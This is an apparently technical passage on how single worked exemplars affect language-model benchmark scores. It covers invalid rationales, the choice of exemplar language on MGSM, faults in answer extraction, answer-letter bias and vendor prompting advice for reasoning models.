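Invalid steps hurt performance less than any other change. The model didn't copy the bad logic, and when its final answer was right, its own steps were almost always valid. It did copy the fault in unrelated rationales. In 15 of the 20 solutions that Wang and colleagues checked, it wrote about something other than the question. They conclude that a rationale has to be relevant to its question and in a sensible order, but that its validity matters only a little.

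"Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting" probably understates how much the validity of the rationale affects scores. It reports that prompts with invalid rationales keep 80–90% of the performance of prompts with valid ones, but that percentage includes the 15.4% that the model scores on GSM8K without any rationale. Valid rationales add 33 points to that score, while invalid ones add 24, or 73% as much.

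Wang and colleagues also think a systematic difference between the two prompts is unlikely, but their own counts contradict this. The model answered 196 questions correctly with only one of the two prompts, 134 with the valid prompt and 62 with the invalid one. The 9-point difference is about five standard errors, so chance can't explain it.

Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, repeated the test on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that language models found difficult at the time. They used OpenAI's Codex and three exemplars per task. One invalid rationale reduces "not not True" to "not True" on the grounds that English doesn't permit multiple negatives. On average, invalid rationales did almost as well as valid ones and better than answer-only prompts. Results varied widely between tasks, and on some of them the invalid rationales beat the valid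 ones.

They also found that the published exemplars for three of the tasks already contained mistakes. In one, −41 became −61 partway through a calculation, but the result was still given as 123, the product of −41 and −3. The original writers confirmed all three errors. Evaluators who reuse a well-known prompt should therefore check its working, even if the answers are right.

### An exemplar that stopped one step early

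One faulty exemplar did change a score substantially. In an early version of Zhou and colleagues' four-exemplar plain prompt, one question asks how much change Sandy gets from a $20 bill after spending $17 on drinks. The rationale left out the subtraction and gave $17 as the answer. Adding the subtraction raised code-davinci-002's GSM8K score from 62.77% to 68.61%, or 77 more correct answers. The answer-only prompt had the same wrong answer, and correcting it lowered the score slightly, from 18.65% to 17.06%.

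This fault differs from the ones Wang and colleagues introduced, because their invalid rationales still ended by answering the question. A model that imitates the Sandy exemplar may stop at an intermediate result and give a wrong answer even if its arithmetic is correct. This is a guess, because Zhou and colleagues mention the correction only in a footnote and don't analyse the errors. But it suggests that an evaluator should first check that the exemplar's rationale answers the question.

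### Newer models

Models with more training on a task seem to depend less on the exemplar's steps. Wang and colleagues saw this in 2022 with Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained on worked solutions to arithmetic and factual questions. None of their changes affected its scores much, including the unrelated rationales that had lowered text-davinci-002's score below its answer-only score.

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports a similar result for three Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. The prompts contained four or eight exemplars, some with solutions written by stronger models. Adding noise to the exemplars did not significantly lower scores on GSM8K or MATH in most settings, and the largest model sometimes did slightly better with noisy exemplars than with clean ones. The paper suggests that these models may ignore the exemplars and solve the problems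 as they would without any.

Errors in exemplars can still lower accuracy if there are enough of them. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compared correct exemplars with ones that had a false rationale or a false final answer. With four or five exemplars, accuracy barely differed. With 40, false rationales halved accuracy on GSM8K and on questions about dates, but hardly affected it on coin-flip questions, which have only two possible answers. According to the paper, the model relies mainly on what it learned in training when the prompt is short, but many consistent examples can override that training.

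If that pattern holds for a single exemplar, one invalid rationale should lower a current model's score on familiar arithmetic only slightly. These experiments didn't test that directly, since they all used several exemplars. An evaluator can easily test it by scoring a model with the valid Elsa rationale and then with the invalid one from the table above. If the two scores are the same on a benchmark that the model hasn't saturated, the model is probably not relying on the example's logic, though it may still be copying the example's layout.

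## Choosing the language of the example

An evaluator who tests a model in Swahili can translate the worked example or leave it in English. The example's question and rationale can also be in different languages. For instance, an evaluator could follow the Swahili version of the Elsa question, which begins "Elsa ana matufaha 5", with the English rationale. This would show the model how to read a problem in one language and solve it in another. The table lists the main combinations for a Swahili benchmark.

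| Test question | Exemplar's question | Rationale | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Swahili | Swahili | Understanding Swahili and reasoning in it |
| Swahili | Swahili | English | Understanding Swahili and reasoning in English |
| Swahili | English | English | Solving Swahili questions after an example with no Swahili in it |
| Swahili | German | English | Moving from a foreign language to English, without having seen Swahili |
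| Swahili | English | Swahili | Reasoning in Swahili after a question in English |
| English (translated from Swahili) | English | English | Reasoning in English, plus the quality of the translation |

Evaluators have little reason to pair an English question with a Swahili rationale, because anyone who can write the rationale in Swahili can usually translate the question too.

### PaLM and GPT-3

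Shi, Suzgun and colleagues (2022) introduced MGSM in *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* and tested most of these combinations on the 540-billion-parameter PaLM and on text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. PaLM's prompts held six exemplars, including the ones about Leah's chocolates and Shawn's toys. GPT-3's prompts held six if they fitted and fewer otherwise, sometimes only one.

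The table gives average accuracy in percent. The high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text, are German, French, Spanish, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. The low-resource ones are Thai, Telugu, Bengali and Swahili. "Native" means the language of the test question. The mixed prompt had one exemplar each in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese.

| Exemplars' questions | Rationales | PaLM, high | PaLM, low | GPT-3, high | GPT-3, low |
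|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | Native | 47.9 | 44.9 | 34.7 | 7.2 |
| Native | English | 52.3 | 46.8 | 39.4 | 13.9 |
| Mixed | English | 48.7 | 46.3 | – | – |
| English | English | 35.5 | 26.6 | – | – |
| English, with the test question translated | English | 56.3 | 51.2 | 47.5 | 40.7 |

(The paper gives 50.0 and 39.4 for PaLM's high-resource scores with mixed and English exemplars, but those two averages include English test questions and the others don't. The table leaves English out throughout.)

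The language of the examples' questions affected PaLM's scores more than the language of their rationales. With English rationales, switching the questions from English to the native language raised the average score by 16.8 points in high-resource languages and 20.2 in low-resource ones. Switching native rationales to English added only 4.4 and 1.9 points. English rationales produced an unusually large gain in Swahili, from 35.2% to 44.4%, but lowered the score in Thai from 52.8% to 49.6%.

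Exemplars could help even when none were in the test language. PaLM solved 46.8% of the Thai questions with the mixed prompt, which contained no Thai, compared with 17.2% with English exemplars. Shi, Suzgun and colleagues call the mixed prompt significantly better than the English one in every other language, but they report no statistical test. In Spanish, the mixed prompt led by only seven questions out of 250.

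Translating the test questions into English with Google Translate gave both models their best averages and nearly tripled GPT-3's score on low-resource languages. Much of GPT-3's difficulty was therefore with the languages, not the arithmetic. Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023) asked in *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* whether a model could get the same benefit by translating the questions itself. With eight exemplars, self-translation raised LLaMA's MGSM score from 7.4% to 10.0% at 13 billion parameters and from 15.5% to 16.3% at 30 billion. These gains are small, and both models still solved few of the problems.

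### Eight later models

Tu, Xue and Shi (2025), in *Blessing of Multilinguality*, ran a better-controlled comparison. For each test question, they drew six of MGSM's eight solved problems and used the same six in every condition, changing only the language of the examples' questions and labels. The rationales were always in English. They tested eight instruction-tuned models with greedy decoding.

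They compared the prompts with McNemar's test. If a model solves *b* questions only with the first prompt and *c* only with the second, the test computes

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the four low-resource languages, Llama-3.1-8B solved 183 questions only with native exemplars and 69 only with English ones, which gives 50.7. For GPT-4o Mini the counts were 39 and 45, which gives 0.3.

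The table shows average accuracy in those four languages.

| Model | English | Mixed | Native | Significant differences from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 64.2% | 60.2% | 62.1% | Mixed worse |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.1% | 66.0% | 68.5% | Mixed and native better |
| Qwen2-7B | 43.7% | 47.5% | 55.4% | Mixed and native better |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.4% | 59.5% | 60.3% | None |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 57.0% | 63.3% | 65.8% | Mixed and native better |
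| Aya Expanse 8B | 29.4% | 30.1% | 32.6% | Native better |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.2% | 51.0% | 54.9% | Mixed and native better |
| GPT-4o Mini | 85.8% | 84.7% | 85.2% | None |

Tu and colleagues write that native and mixed exemplars significantly outperform English ones. On MGSM, native exemplars do so with five of the eight models and mixed exemplars with only four. In high-resource languages, those counts are four and three. The tests also treat the four translations of each problem as unrelated questions, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Aya's gain (*p* = 0.03) might not be significant under a stricter test.

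The language of the exemplars changes which model scores highest. Llama-3-8B leads the six open models with English exemplars but comes third with native ones, behind Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral NeMo. In Swahili alone, Llama-3-8B leads Mistral NeMo by 17.2 points with English exemplars (59.2% against 42.0%) but by only 0.4 points with native ones (58.4% against 58.0%).

A one-exemplar prompt can't mix exemplar languages, but the exemplar's question can be in a third language. Tu and colleagues tried this with all six exemplars in French, Chinese or Japanese. Japanese exemplars raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on low-resource languages to 68.1%, almost the same as with native-language exemplars, but lowered Llama-3-8B's to 62.2%.

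Some of the benefit doesn't depend on translating the example. Another experiment kept the exemplars in English and put an unrelated Wikipedia sentence before each one. Using sentences in several languages instead of only English raised the average score on low-resource languages by 6.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.2 for Mistral NeMo, but made almost no difference for the other four models tested.

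### What the one-shot results show

All the comparisons above between English and native-language exemplars used six exemplars. The one-shot evidence is limited and concerns the language of the rationale.

GPT-3's input limit left room for only one exemplar in Russian, Thai, Telugu and Bengali. For each language, the exemplar's question was in that language. The table gives the number of questions GPT-3 solved out of 250.

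| Language | Native rationale | English rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 71 | 71 |
| Thai | 27 | 49 |
| Telugu | 1 | 14 |
| Bengali | 16 | 24 |

Shi, Suzgun and colleagues don't publish per-question results, but the total scores limit how large the noise in the difference can be. Even if the model never answered the same question correctly with both prompts, which would make the noise largest, the difference would be 2.5 standard errors for Thai and 3.4 for Telugu. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for those two languages, but for Bengali the difference could be as little as 1.3 standard errors. The English-rationale prompts also had an English cue, "Step-by-Step Answer:", after the test question, which may account for part of the gain.

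PaLM was also tested one-shot, but only with the question and rationale both in the native language. It averaged 39.7% in high-resource languages and 34.8% in low-resource ones, 8 to 10 points below its scores with six examples. These scores don't show whether translating a single example helps, because there was no one-shot run with an English example.

An evaluator can measure this by running the Elsa exemplar with its question in English and then in Swahili, keeping the rationale in English. MGSM has only 250 Swahili questions, so one such pair of runs can miss small differences. When Tu and colleagues switched from English to native exemplars, about a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's marks in low-resource languages changed. At that rate, the difference between the two Swahili scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so it would have to exceed 6 points to be convincing. Only 8% of GPT-4o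 Mini's marks changed, which lowers the threshold to about 3.6 points.

### The language the model reasons in

A model tends to copy the language of the rationale along with its layout. An exemplar entirely in English is ambiguous, because the model could infer from it either that it should always answer in English or that it should answer in the language of the question. A Swahili question with an English rationale fits only the first reading. This may be one reason native-language questions helped PaLM so much even though the rationales stayed in English. An evaluator can check this by recording the language of each output.

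Reasoning models often think in English whatever the language of the question. Two studies from October 2025 measured how accuracy changes when they think in another language. Neither study included worked examples in its prompts, so the results apply to translating an example's rationale only if the translation changes the language the model reasons in.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, first told models to think in the language of the question. They then tried a stronger method, starting the model's reasoning for it with a sentence in that language, such as the German for "By request, I will begin to think in German". The table shows some of the MGSM results for Qwen3-14B, with the share of reasoning sentences in the requested language.

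| Language | Accuracy, instruction | Share in language | Accuracy, opening sentence | Share in language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 62% | 4% | 48% | 87% |
| Telugu | 73% | 2% | 72% | 92% |
| Bengali | 81% | 1% | 79% | 89% |
| Thai | 89% | 0% | 90% | 88% |
| Japanese | 82% | 1% | 84% | 87% |
| Spanish | 91% | 2% | 88% | 82% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that forcing the language generally lowers accuracy, especially in low-resource languages. For this model, the drop was large only in Swahili. The larger Qwen3-32B lost more, including 17 points in Swahili, but the opening sentence seems to lower accuracy somewhat apart from changing the language. In Russian, Qwen3-32B already wrote 96% of its reasoning in Russian when instructed to, yet the opening sentence lowered its accuracy from 92% to 74%. Even in English, its score fell from 94% to 88%.

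A further experiment better isolates the quality of the reasoning. The team gave a 14-billion-parameter R1 model a question in one language, along with the reasoning it had written for the same question in another language. Reasoning written in Chinese raised accuracy on Telugu questions from 28% to 87%, while reasoning written in Telugu lowered accuracy on Chinese questions from 88% to 40%. The model could evidently use good reasoning on Telugu questions, but it couldn't produce much of it in Telugu.

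In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the question's language on MGSM and on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 expert-level science questions. Averaged over four runs, Qwen3-32B generally did better when reasoning in English. The advantage of English was larger for low-resource languages than for high-resource ones, and larger on the science questions than on MGSM. Results on grade-school problems may therefore understate how much a non-English rationale lowers scores on a harder benchmark.

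Reasoning in English also carries a risk that the model will mistranslate the question. Saji and colleagues had GPT-4o Mini examine the wrong answers that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, gave on MGSM when it reasoned in English. GPT-4o Mini attributed 77% of the errors in low-resource languages to mistranslation, compared with 30% in high-resource languages. These are percentages of the errors, not of all answers, so English can still be the better choice overall.

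### Translation quality and token cost

A badly translated exemplar could lower the score regardless of which language it is in. Shi, Suzgun and colleagues paid professional translators to translate MGSM's test questions and had them promise not to use machine translation. Etxaniz and colleagues used Google Translate for some of their prompts on other benchmarks and warned that such translations are generally worse than native text.

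For simple arithmetic, the difference between a native example and a machine-translated one may be negligible. When Tu and colleagues replaced native exemplars with machine-translated ones, the six open models' average scores on the low-resource MGSM languages each changed by less than a point, and three rose. But the rationales stayed in English, so this doesn't test machine-translated rationales, in which a wrong word could break a step.

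Errors in translated test questions lower scores much more. When the team translated the Thai questions into English, all six open models scored between 46.4% and 48.0%. On the original Thai questions, the same models had scored from 40.8% to 82.8% with English exemplars. Such different models would be unlikely to score so similarly unless the translation had spoiled about half of the questions. Translating the Swahili questions, by contrast, raised Qwen2-7B's score from 20.8% to 72.4%.

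The same example also takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, keep common strings whole and break rare ones into small pieces. They are trained mostly on text in English and a few other languages. With PaLM's tokenizer, an MGSM exemplar averages 95 tokens in English, 130 in Swahili, 173 in Bengali, 193 in Thai and 199 in Telugu.

GPT-3's prompts had six exemplars in Swahili but only one in Telugu, which makes its scores in the two languages hard to compare. A one-shot prompt avoids that problem, but a model that follows a Telugu example and reasons in Telugu still needs roughly twice as many tokens as in English for the same steps, so a fixed output limit cuts off more of its answers. Tu and colleagues allowed 500 tokens per answer on MGSM, which would be tight for a long solution in Telugu, though their English rationales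 probably kept most solutions short.

### Answers that the scoring program misses

The exemplar's language can also change the score by affecting whether the scoring program recognizes the model's answer. In XL-WiC, another of Tu and colleagues' benchmarks, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and the program looks for a fixed label such as "Yes" or "No". With English exemplars, GPT-4o Mini scored 4.1% on the Japanese questions and 5.4% on the Chinese ones, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The model probably answered in Japanese and Chinese, using words the program didn't recognize. Native exemplars raised its average over nine high-resource languages from 47.2% to 72.2%. Much of this gain probably came from the answer format, though Tu and colleagues treat gains like it as better transfer between languages.

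MGSM is less vulnerable, because its answers are numbers in the digits 0 to 9 in every language and the team's program took the last number in the text. Extraction can still fail, because Bengali and Thai have their own digits, and a program that searches only for 0 to 9 will miss an answer written in them. German uses a comma as the decimal mark, so the price of Maria's soap becomes 48,00, which a program that deletes commas will read as 4,800.

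Rules that find the answer by matching a phrase need a version for every language, and sometimes more than one. In MGSM's German exemplars, the solution about Roger's tennis balls ends with "Die Antwort ist 11", while the others end with "Die Antwort lautet" and the number. A program that matches only one of these phrases will mark some correct answers wrong, and which ones it misses will depend on the exemplar in the prompt.

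## Telling better reasoning from a better answer format

Scoring programs miss correct answers in English too, and an exemplar can change how many they miss. Suppose a model solves the Elsa question zero-shot and ends with "`\boxed{12}` apples, 7 of them Anna's". (Many models mark their final answer with `\boxed{}`, a command that draws a box in typeset mathematics.) A program that takes the last number in the text records 7 and marks the answer wrong. If the prompt contains an exemplar that ends with "The answer is" and a number, the model will probably end its solution the same way, and the program will record 12.

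Let *r* be the share of questions for which the model's final answer is correct, and *s* the share of those correct answers that the program reads correctly. If the program never marks a wrong answer right, the score is *r* × *s*. Here is an invented case:

| Prompt | Correct answers (*r*) | Read correctly (*s*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 90% | 85% | 76.5% |
| One-shot | 88% | 99% | 87.1% |

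The exemplar raises the score by 10.6 points although the model solves 2% fewer of the questions, and a published table would show only the score.

### A fault in the scoring of GSM8K

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* found this fault in two open-source evaluation frameworks, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, which take the last number in the output as the answer to a GSM8K question. But models often put their zero-shot answers in a box, and the study's own prompts told them to. The researchers changed the script to read the number inside the box. The table gives the results for the two 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models.

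| Benchmark and prompt | Instruction-tuned | Base |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, zero-shot, last number | 91.58% | 84.69% |
| GSM8K, zero-shot, number in the box | 95.83% | 90.27% |
| GSM8K, eight exemplars | 95.75% | 90.52% |
| MATH, zero-shot | 81.64% | 70.60% |
| MATH, eight exemplars | 81.30% | 75.82% |

With the original script, eight exemplars seem to add 4.2 points to the instruction-tuned model's GSM8K score and 5.8 to the base model's. The corrected script counts 56 more of the instruction-tuned model's zero-shot answers as correct, which puts its zero-shot score one question above its score with exemplars. The base model's gain from exemplars shrinks to a quarter of a point.

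This comparison slightly favours the zero-shot prompt, because the researchers seem to have corrected only the zero-shot scores. If the program also misread some answers to prompts with exemplars, those answers still count as wrong. In later experiments, the researchers applied the corrected rule to every prompt. Few-shot prompts still did no better than zero-shot ones for most of the stronger models, whichever of seven methods they used to choose the exemplars.

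The base model also gained 5.2 points from exemplars on MATH. The researchers give no corrected zero-shot score for that benchmark, so the gain could come from better reasoning or a better answer format. They noticed that base models, especially small ones, tended to repeat themselves or add new questions after answering, and exemplars might reduce both problems.

### Replacing the exemplar with "xxx"

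To find out which part of the exemplars helped, the researchers replaced the exemplar text with "xxx" in stages. They replaced the questions first, then the rationales as well, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is ...". GSM8K scores fell at each stage. Exemplars that kept only the closing phrase still helped, but when all the text was replaced, scores were about the same as with the zero-shot prompt.

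The researchers conclude that exemplars mainly show the model how to lay out its answer. The result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because they scored these runs with the faulty last-number rule. Scores also fell when they removed the rationales but kept the closing phrase, so the phrase alone didn't account for the whole gain. The rationales may have helped with the layout or with the reasoning, and scoring the same outputs with the corrected rule would help show which.

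A second experiment comes closer to separating better reasoning from a better answer format. The noise tests described earlier included exemplars with every word replaced by "XXX" and probably used the corrected rule. In most settings, the noise barely changed the Qwen2.5 models' scores. Exemplars without content therefore seem to lose their benefit mainly when the scoring program depends on the layout.

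### What the correction left unexplained

After the correction, Llama-3.2-1B, a small recent model, and two older models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B, still did clearly better with eight exemplars than with none. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did best zero-shot, so even fairly small recent models may not need exemplars for these problems.

The researchers overstate their case when they argue that, because the correction removed the effect of format, exemplars must have improved the weaker models' reasoning. The correction reads the number in the box, so it helps only if the model writes a box, and weaker models are more likely to ignore the instruction to write one. Exemplars may also show a weak model when to stop. Better reasoning is still a plausible explanation, because these models have probably seen fewer worked solutions in training.

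The paper's main conclusion, that exemplars don't improve reasoning in strong models, is also partly circular, because its appendix defines a strong model as one that scores higher zero-shot than with exemplars. The informative finding is which models meet that definition.

The researchers then tested whether ordinary exemplars were too easy. They replaced the rationales with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model from the same family as the tested models. R1's solutions were so long that the researchers used at most four per prompt. Both kinds generally did better than the usual eight exemplars, and six Qwen2.5-Max solutions raised Qwen2.5-72B above its zero-shot score on MATH. In most other settings, the zero-shot prompt was as good or better. The models also didn't start checking their own work as R1 does.

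The researchers' explanation is that strong models ignore exemplars. As evidence, they plot how much attention Qwen2.5-7B gives each part of the prompt while it answers a GSM8K question, and the exemplars get little. But a model could learn a layout from a few words, even if it gives the exemplar little attention on average. Better exemplars also raised the models' scores, which wouldn't have happened if the models ignored exemplars.

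The marks on individual questions also count against this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B got 183 GSM8K questions wrong zero-shot and 182 wrong with eight exemplars, but only 91 questions were wrong both times. The exemplars therefore changed the mark on 183 of the 1,319 questions, or about one in seven. With that many changes, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1 point, so a true gain or loss of up to 2 points could go unnoticed.

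Exemplars can also make answers harder to read. The same study tried them on multiple-choice questions, with these results for instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models:

| Questions | Model size | Zero-shot | With exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 7B | 79.85% | 25.14% |
| CSQA | 72B | 84.93% | 81.24% |
| Law school test, reading | 7B | 71.75% | 3.72% |
| Law school test, reading | 72B | 84.24% | 36.92% |

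Guessing among five options would give 20%, so a score of 3.72% almost certainly means that most outputs contained no answer the scoring program could extract. The researchers report that exemplars made the models repeat themselves and write illogical text, and they treat the drop as evidence that zero-shot prompting is more reliable. It was more reliable here, but the scores don't show how much worse the models reasoned with exemplars.

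The study has other limits as evidence about one-shot prompts. Most of its prompts contained eight exemplars, all the models were open and had up to 72 billion parameters, and the main conclusions rest on two mathematics benchmarks. The researchers ran each setting once, with greedy decoding, and gave no error ranges. One exemplar can show an answer format as well as eight can, so the format effect probably carries over to one-shot prompts, though its size may differ.

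### The prompt used for comparison

The measured effect of exemplars also depends on what the model does without them. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured how five exemplars affected 29 open instruction-tuned models. These exemplars had questions and answers but no rationales, because the aim was to get answers without reasoning.

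The team built that no-reasoning condition in two ways. In the "requested" baseline, they instructed the model to give only its final answer. In the "forced" baseline, they also started the model's reply with `\boxed{` and limited the rest to 16 tokens. The table shows the average change in accuracy from adding the exemplars to each baseline.

| Benchmark | Requested baseline | Forced baseline |
|---|---|---|
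| GSM8K | −5.67 points | +2.87 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | +21.72 points | +5.65 points |

On GSM8K, the exemplars lowered scores relative to the baseline that only requested a direct answer, but raised them relative to the forced baseline. Models often ignore a request to leave out their working. Without exemplars, 43.7% of the requested answers ran past 16 tokens, and about 63% of these long answers contained some reasoning. With exemplars, only 4.0% were long. The exemplars probably lowered the score by stopping models from working out the answer, which the forced baseline already prevented. In 181 of 406 pairs of models, the choice of baseline also changed which model benefited more from the exemplars.

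The 21.72-point gain on BIG-Bench Hard came almost entirely from better answer formatting. The exemplars raised the share of answers in the required format from 56.0% to 99.0%. When correct answers in the wrong format also counted, the gain fell to 1.42 points. Human raters checked this more lenient scoring rule by reading 215 GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard outputs that counted as correct only under it, and they judged 98.1% of those outputs correct.

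The size of the format effect varies greatly between models. When asked for a bare answer to GSM8K questions, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B left out the required box about four times in five. It scored 11.4% under the strict rule and 40.2% under the lenient one. With chain-of-thought, it scored 96.8% and 97.0%. Reasoning therefore seems to add 85 points under the strict rule and 57 under the lenient one.

Neither baseline is neutral. Under the requested baseline, the wording of the request changes how often models reason. On GSM8K, every answer was long when the prompt gave no instruction about working, and a third were still long when it forbade working "under any circumstances". The forced baseline is steadier, but starting the model's reply can change its answer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely wrote out its working on MATH-500, yet it scored 50.7% when the program began its reply and 36.2% when the program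 didn't.

A worked example includes a rationale, so it should encourage the model to reason. If an evaluator compares it with a prompt that asks for only the answer, the difference in scores combines the effect of the example with the effect of reasoning. A zero-shot prompt that asks the model to reason step by step is a better comparison.

### Prompt type and extraction in cybersecurity tests

The same problem arises outside mathematics. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One task asks which attack techniques a text describes. The scoring program reads only the last line of the output, so a model that names the right techniques in its reasoning but leaves them out of that line gets no credit. A model's score varied by up to 40 points across zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts,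 and the median variation was 7 points.

Each type of prompt produced new outputs, so the 40 points may include real changes in reasoning. Scoring one set of outputs in two ways avoids this problem. On another benchmark, a small cybersecurity model called Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its whole output had to match the correct answer and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. The outputs were the same, so the scoring rule caused the entire gap. Gaps that large are rare, and the median among the eight affected models was 1.3 points.

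Some scoring programs drop unreadable answers instead of marking them wrong, which can make an improvement look like a loss. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions about the causes of software vulnerabilities. Both were correct, so the program reported 100%, but the score across all the questions was 0.2%. With a standardized prompt, decoding and scoring, the model got 70.9%. An exemplar that corrected the answer format could therefore lower the reported score from 100% to about 71% while raising the number of correct answers from 2 to about 709.

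### Bias toward an answer letter

In multiple-choice tests, exemplars can also change which letter a model tends to pick. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, on 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Their few-shot prompts had three exemplars. The correct answer is A for 32.2% of the questions.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Share of "A" answers |
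|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, answer only | 47.6% | 45.9% |
| Three exemplars, answer only | 35.7% | 76.0% |
| Zero-shot, chain-of-thought | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| Three exemplars, chain-of-thought | 40.8% | 68.4% |

With answer-only exemplars, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing A. With chain-of-thought, exemplars lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points, but the share of A answers rose by 16 points. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed the change. (The paper's bias index rises from 0.14 to 0.47 for the answer-only prompts. Its printed formula gives 0.07 and 0.22, but the bias roughly triples either way.)

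The extraction rule may have caused some of the bias in the chain-of-thought rows. The program took the first valid letter in the output, and the model could write at most 256 tokens. In one printed example, the model discusses the options in order, starting with "A) Tuberculosis", and reaches the limit before it chooses. The paper records its answer as A. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that the program found no letter in fewer than 2.5% of outputs, but that figure doesn't include outputs where it took a letter the model hadn't chosen. This problem is less likely with the answer-only prompts, where the model should write just a letter.

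Reordering the options is the usual test for this kind of bias, but the paper's results conflict. Moving every option by one place cut zero-shot accuracy from 47.6% to 20.2%, which is worse than guessing. In another experiment on 1,000 of the questions, accuracy averaged 45.1% over four orders and varied little between them. The first result could be an error that occurred because the program didn't update the answer key after moving the options.

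A single exemplar has only one correct answer, so it can't represent every letter equally. An evaluator can instead reorder the exemplar's options so that its correct answer is A, B, C and D in turn, run the test with each version, and compare how often the model chooses each letter. If the model favours whichever letter the exemplar showed, part of the exemplar effect is a preference for that letter.

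### A procedure for separating the two

An evaluator can check for format effects in four steps. The first two use outputs the evaluator already has, if the full text was saved.

1. Score the same outputs with two extraction rules. A strict rule might accept only a number in a box. A lenient one might look for a box first, then for a number after "The answer is", and then for the last number in the text. Count unreadable answers as wrong under both. If the exemplar effect differs between the rules, part of it comes from extraction.

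2. Read a sample by hand, without knowing which prompt produced each output. Most of the sample should come from outputs on which the two rules disagree, but include some on which they agree, since both can make the same mistake. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* found answers of "100 cents" where the answer key had 1 dollar, and "2:00" where it had 2. Report the error rates for the two groups separately, because the sample contains more disagreements than the full set of outputs.

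3. State the format in the instruction, with the same words in the zero-shot and one-shot prompts. For example, ask the model to reason step by step and end with "The answer is" and a number. The zero-shot prompt then no longer has the disadvantage of an unstated format. Avoid placeholders such as "[answer]", because some models copy them. In the cybersecurity audit, a placeholder in one benchmark's prompt stopped four of the ten models from answering properly.

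4. Test an exemplar that shows only the format. A trivial sum will do: "What is 5 + 7? 5 + 7 = 12. The answer is 12." It shows the layout but gives almost no help with a harder problem. Record the length of the outputs too, since such a short example may lead the model to skip steps.

The results for the invented case at the start of this section might look like this if the lenient rule extracts every answer correctly and the format-only exemplar doesn't change the model's reasoning.

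| Prompt | Last-number rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.5% | 90% |
| Format-only exemplar | 89.1% | 90% |
| Full exemplar | 87.1% | 88% |

Under the last-number rule, showing the answer format with a trivial sum raises the score by 12.6 points, and replacing that sum with the full exemplar then lowers it by 2.0. Under the lenient rule, only the 2-point drop appears, and on a benchmark the size of GSM8K it could still be due to chance.

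## Deciding whether a reasoning model should be given an example

An exemplar can affect how a reasoning model solves a problem as well as how it formats the answer. These models already write long solutions, check their own steps and sometimes try a second method. The Elsa rationale contains only two additions, so a model that imitates it might skip reasoning that it needs on harder questions.

The way developers train these models makes that risk plausible. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on R1, describes an early version called R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning. Each training prompt told the model to reason before answering and gave it a question, but no worked example. A program rewarded correct answers and the required layout but didn't score the reasoning itself. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model's solutions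 grew steadily longer. DeepSeek didn't use human-written solutions at this stage, partly because they often leave out reflection and checking, as most short exemplars do.

### What developers advise

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that few-shot prompts consistently lower R1's performance, and recommends describing the problem directly and specifying the answer format, without examples. The paper gives no scores with this advice, and its results table labels R1's score on the reading benchmark DROP as three-shot.

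OpenAI gives milder advice in *Reasoning best practices* for models such as o3 and o4-mini. It recommends trying a prompt without examples first, then adding a few if the output has complex requirements. The examples should match the instructions closely, because discrepancies may produce poor results. For instance, an exemplar that ends with "The answer is 12" would conflict with an instruction to put the answer in a box. OpenAI also says that telling these models to "think step by step" is unnecessary and sometimes harmful.

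For a later model, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* suggests keeping examples that express a product requirement or "correct a measured gap". In some of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15%. But leaner prompts can also have fewer instructions and shorter tool descriptions, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of examples.

Anthropic is more favourable to examples in *Prompting best practices*, which covers current Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.2. It states that worked examples shape how Claude reasons about similar problems, and recommends giving the problem, the method to apply and the expected answer. Anthropic also finds that a general request to think thoroughly often works better than a step-by-step plan written by a person, so an exemplar that names the method may suit Claude better than one that spells out every step. In an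 earlier guide, Anthropic wrote that Claude follows reasoning patterns similar to those in its examples, which could help or hurt depending on the pattern.

These guides are mainly for people who build products. Two papers from 2025 tested worked examples on competition mathematics, and their results seem to contradict each other.

### Long exemplars that lowered scores
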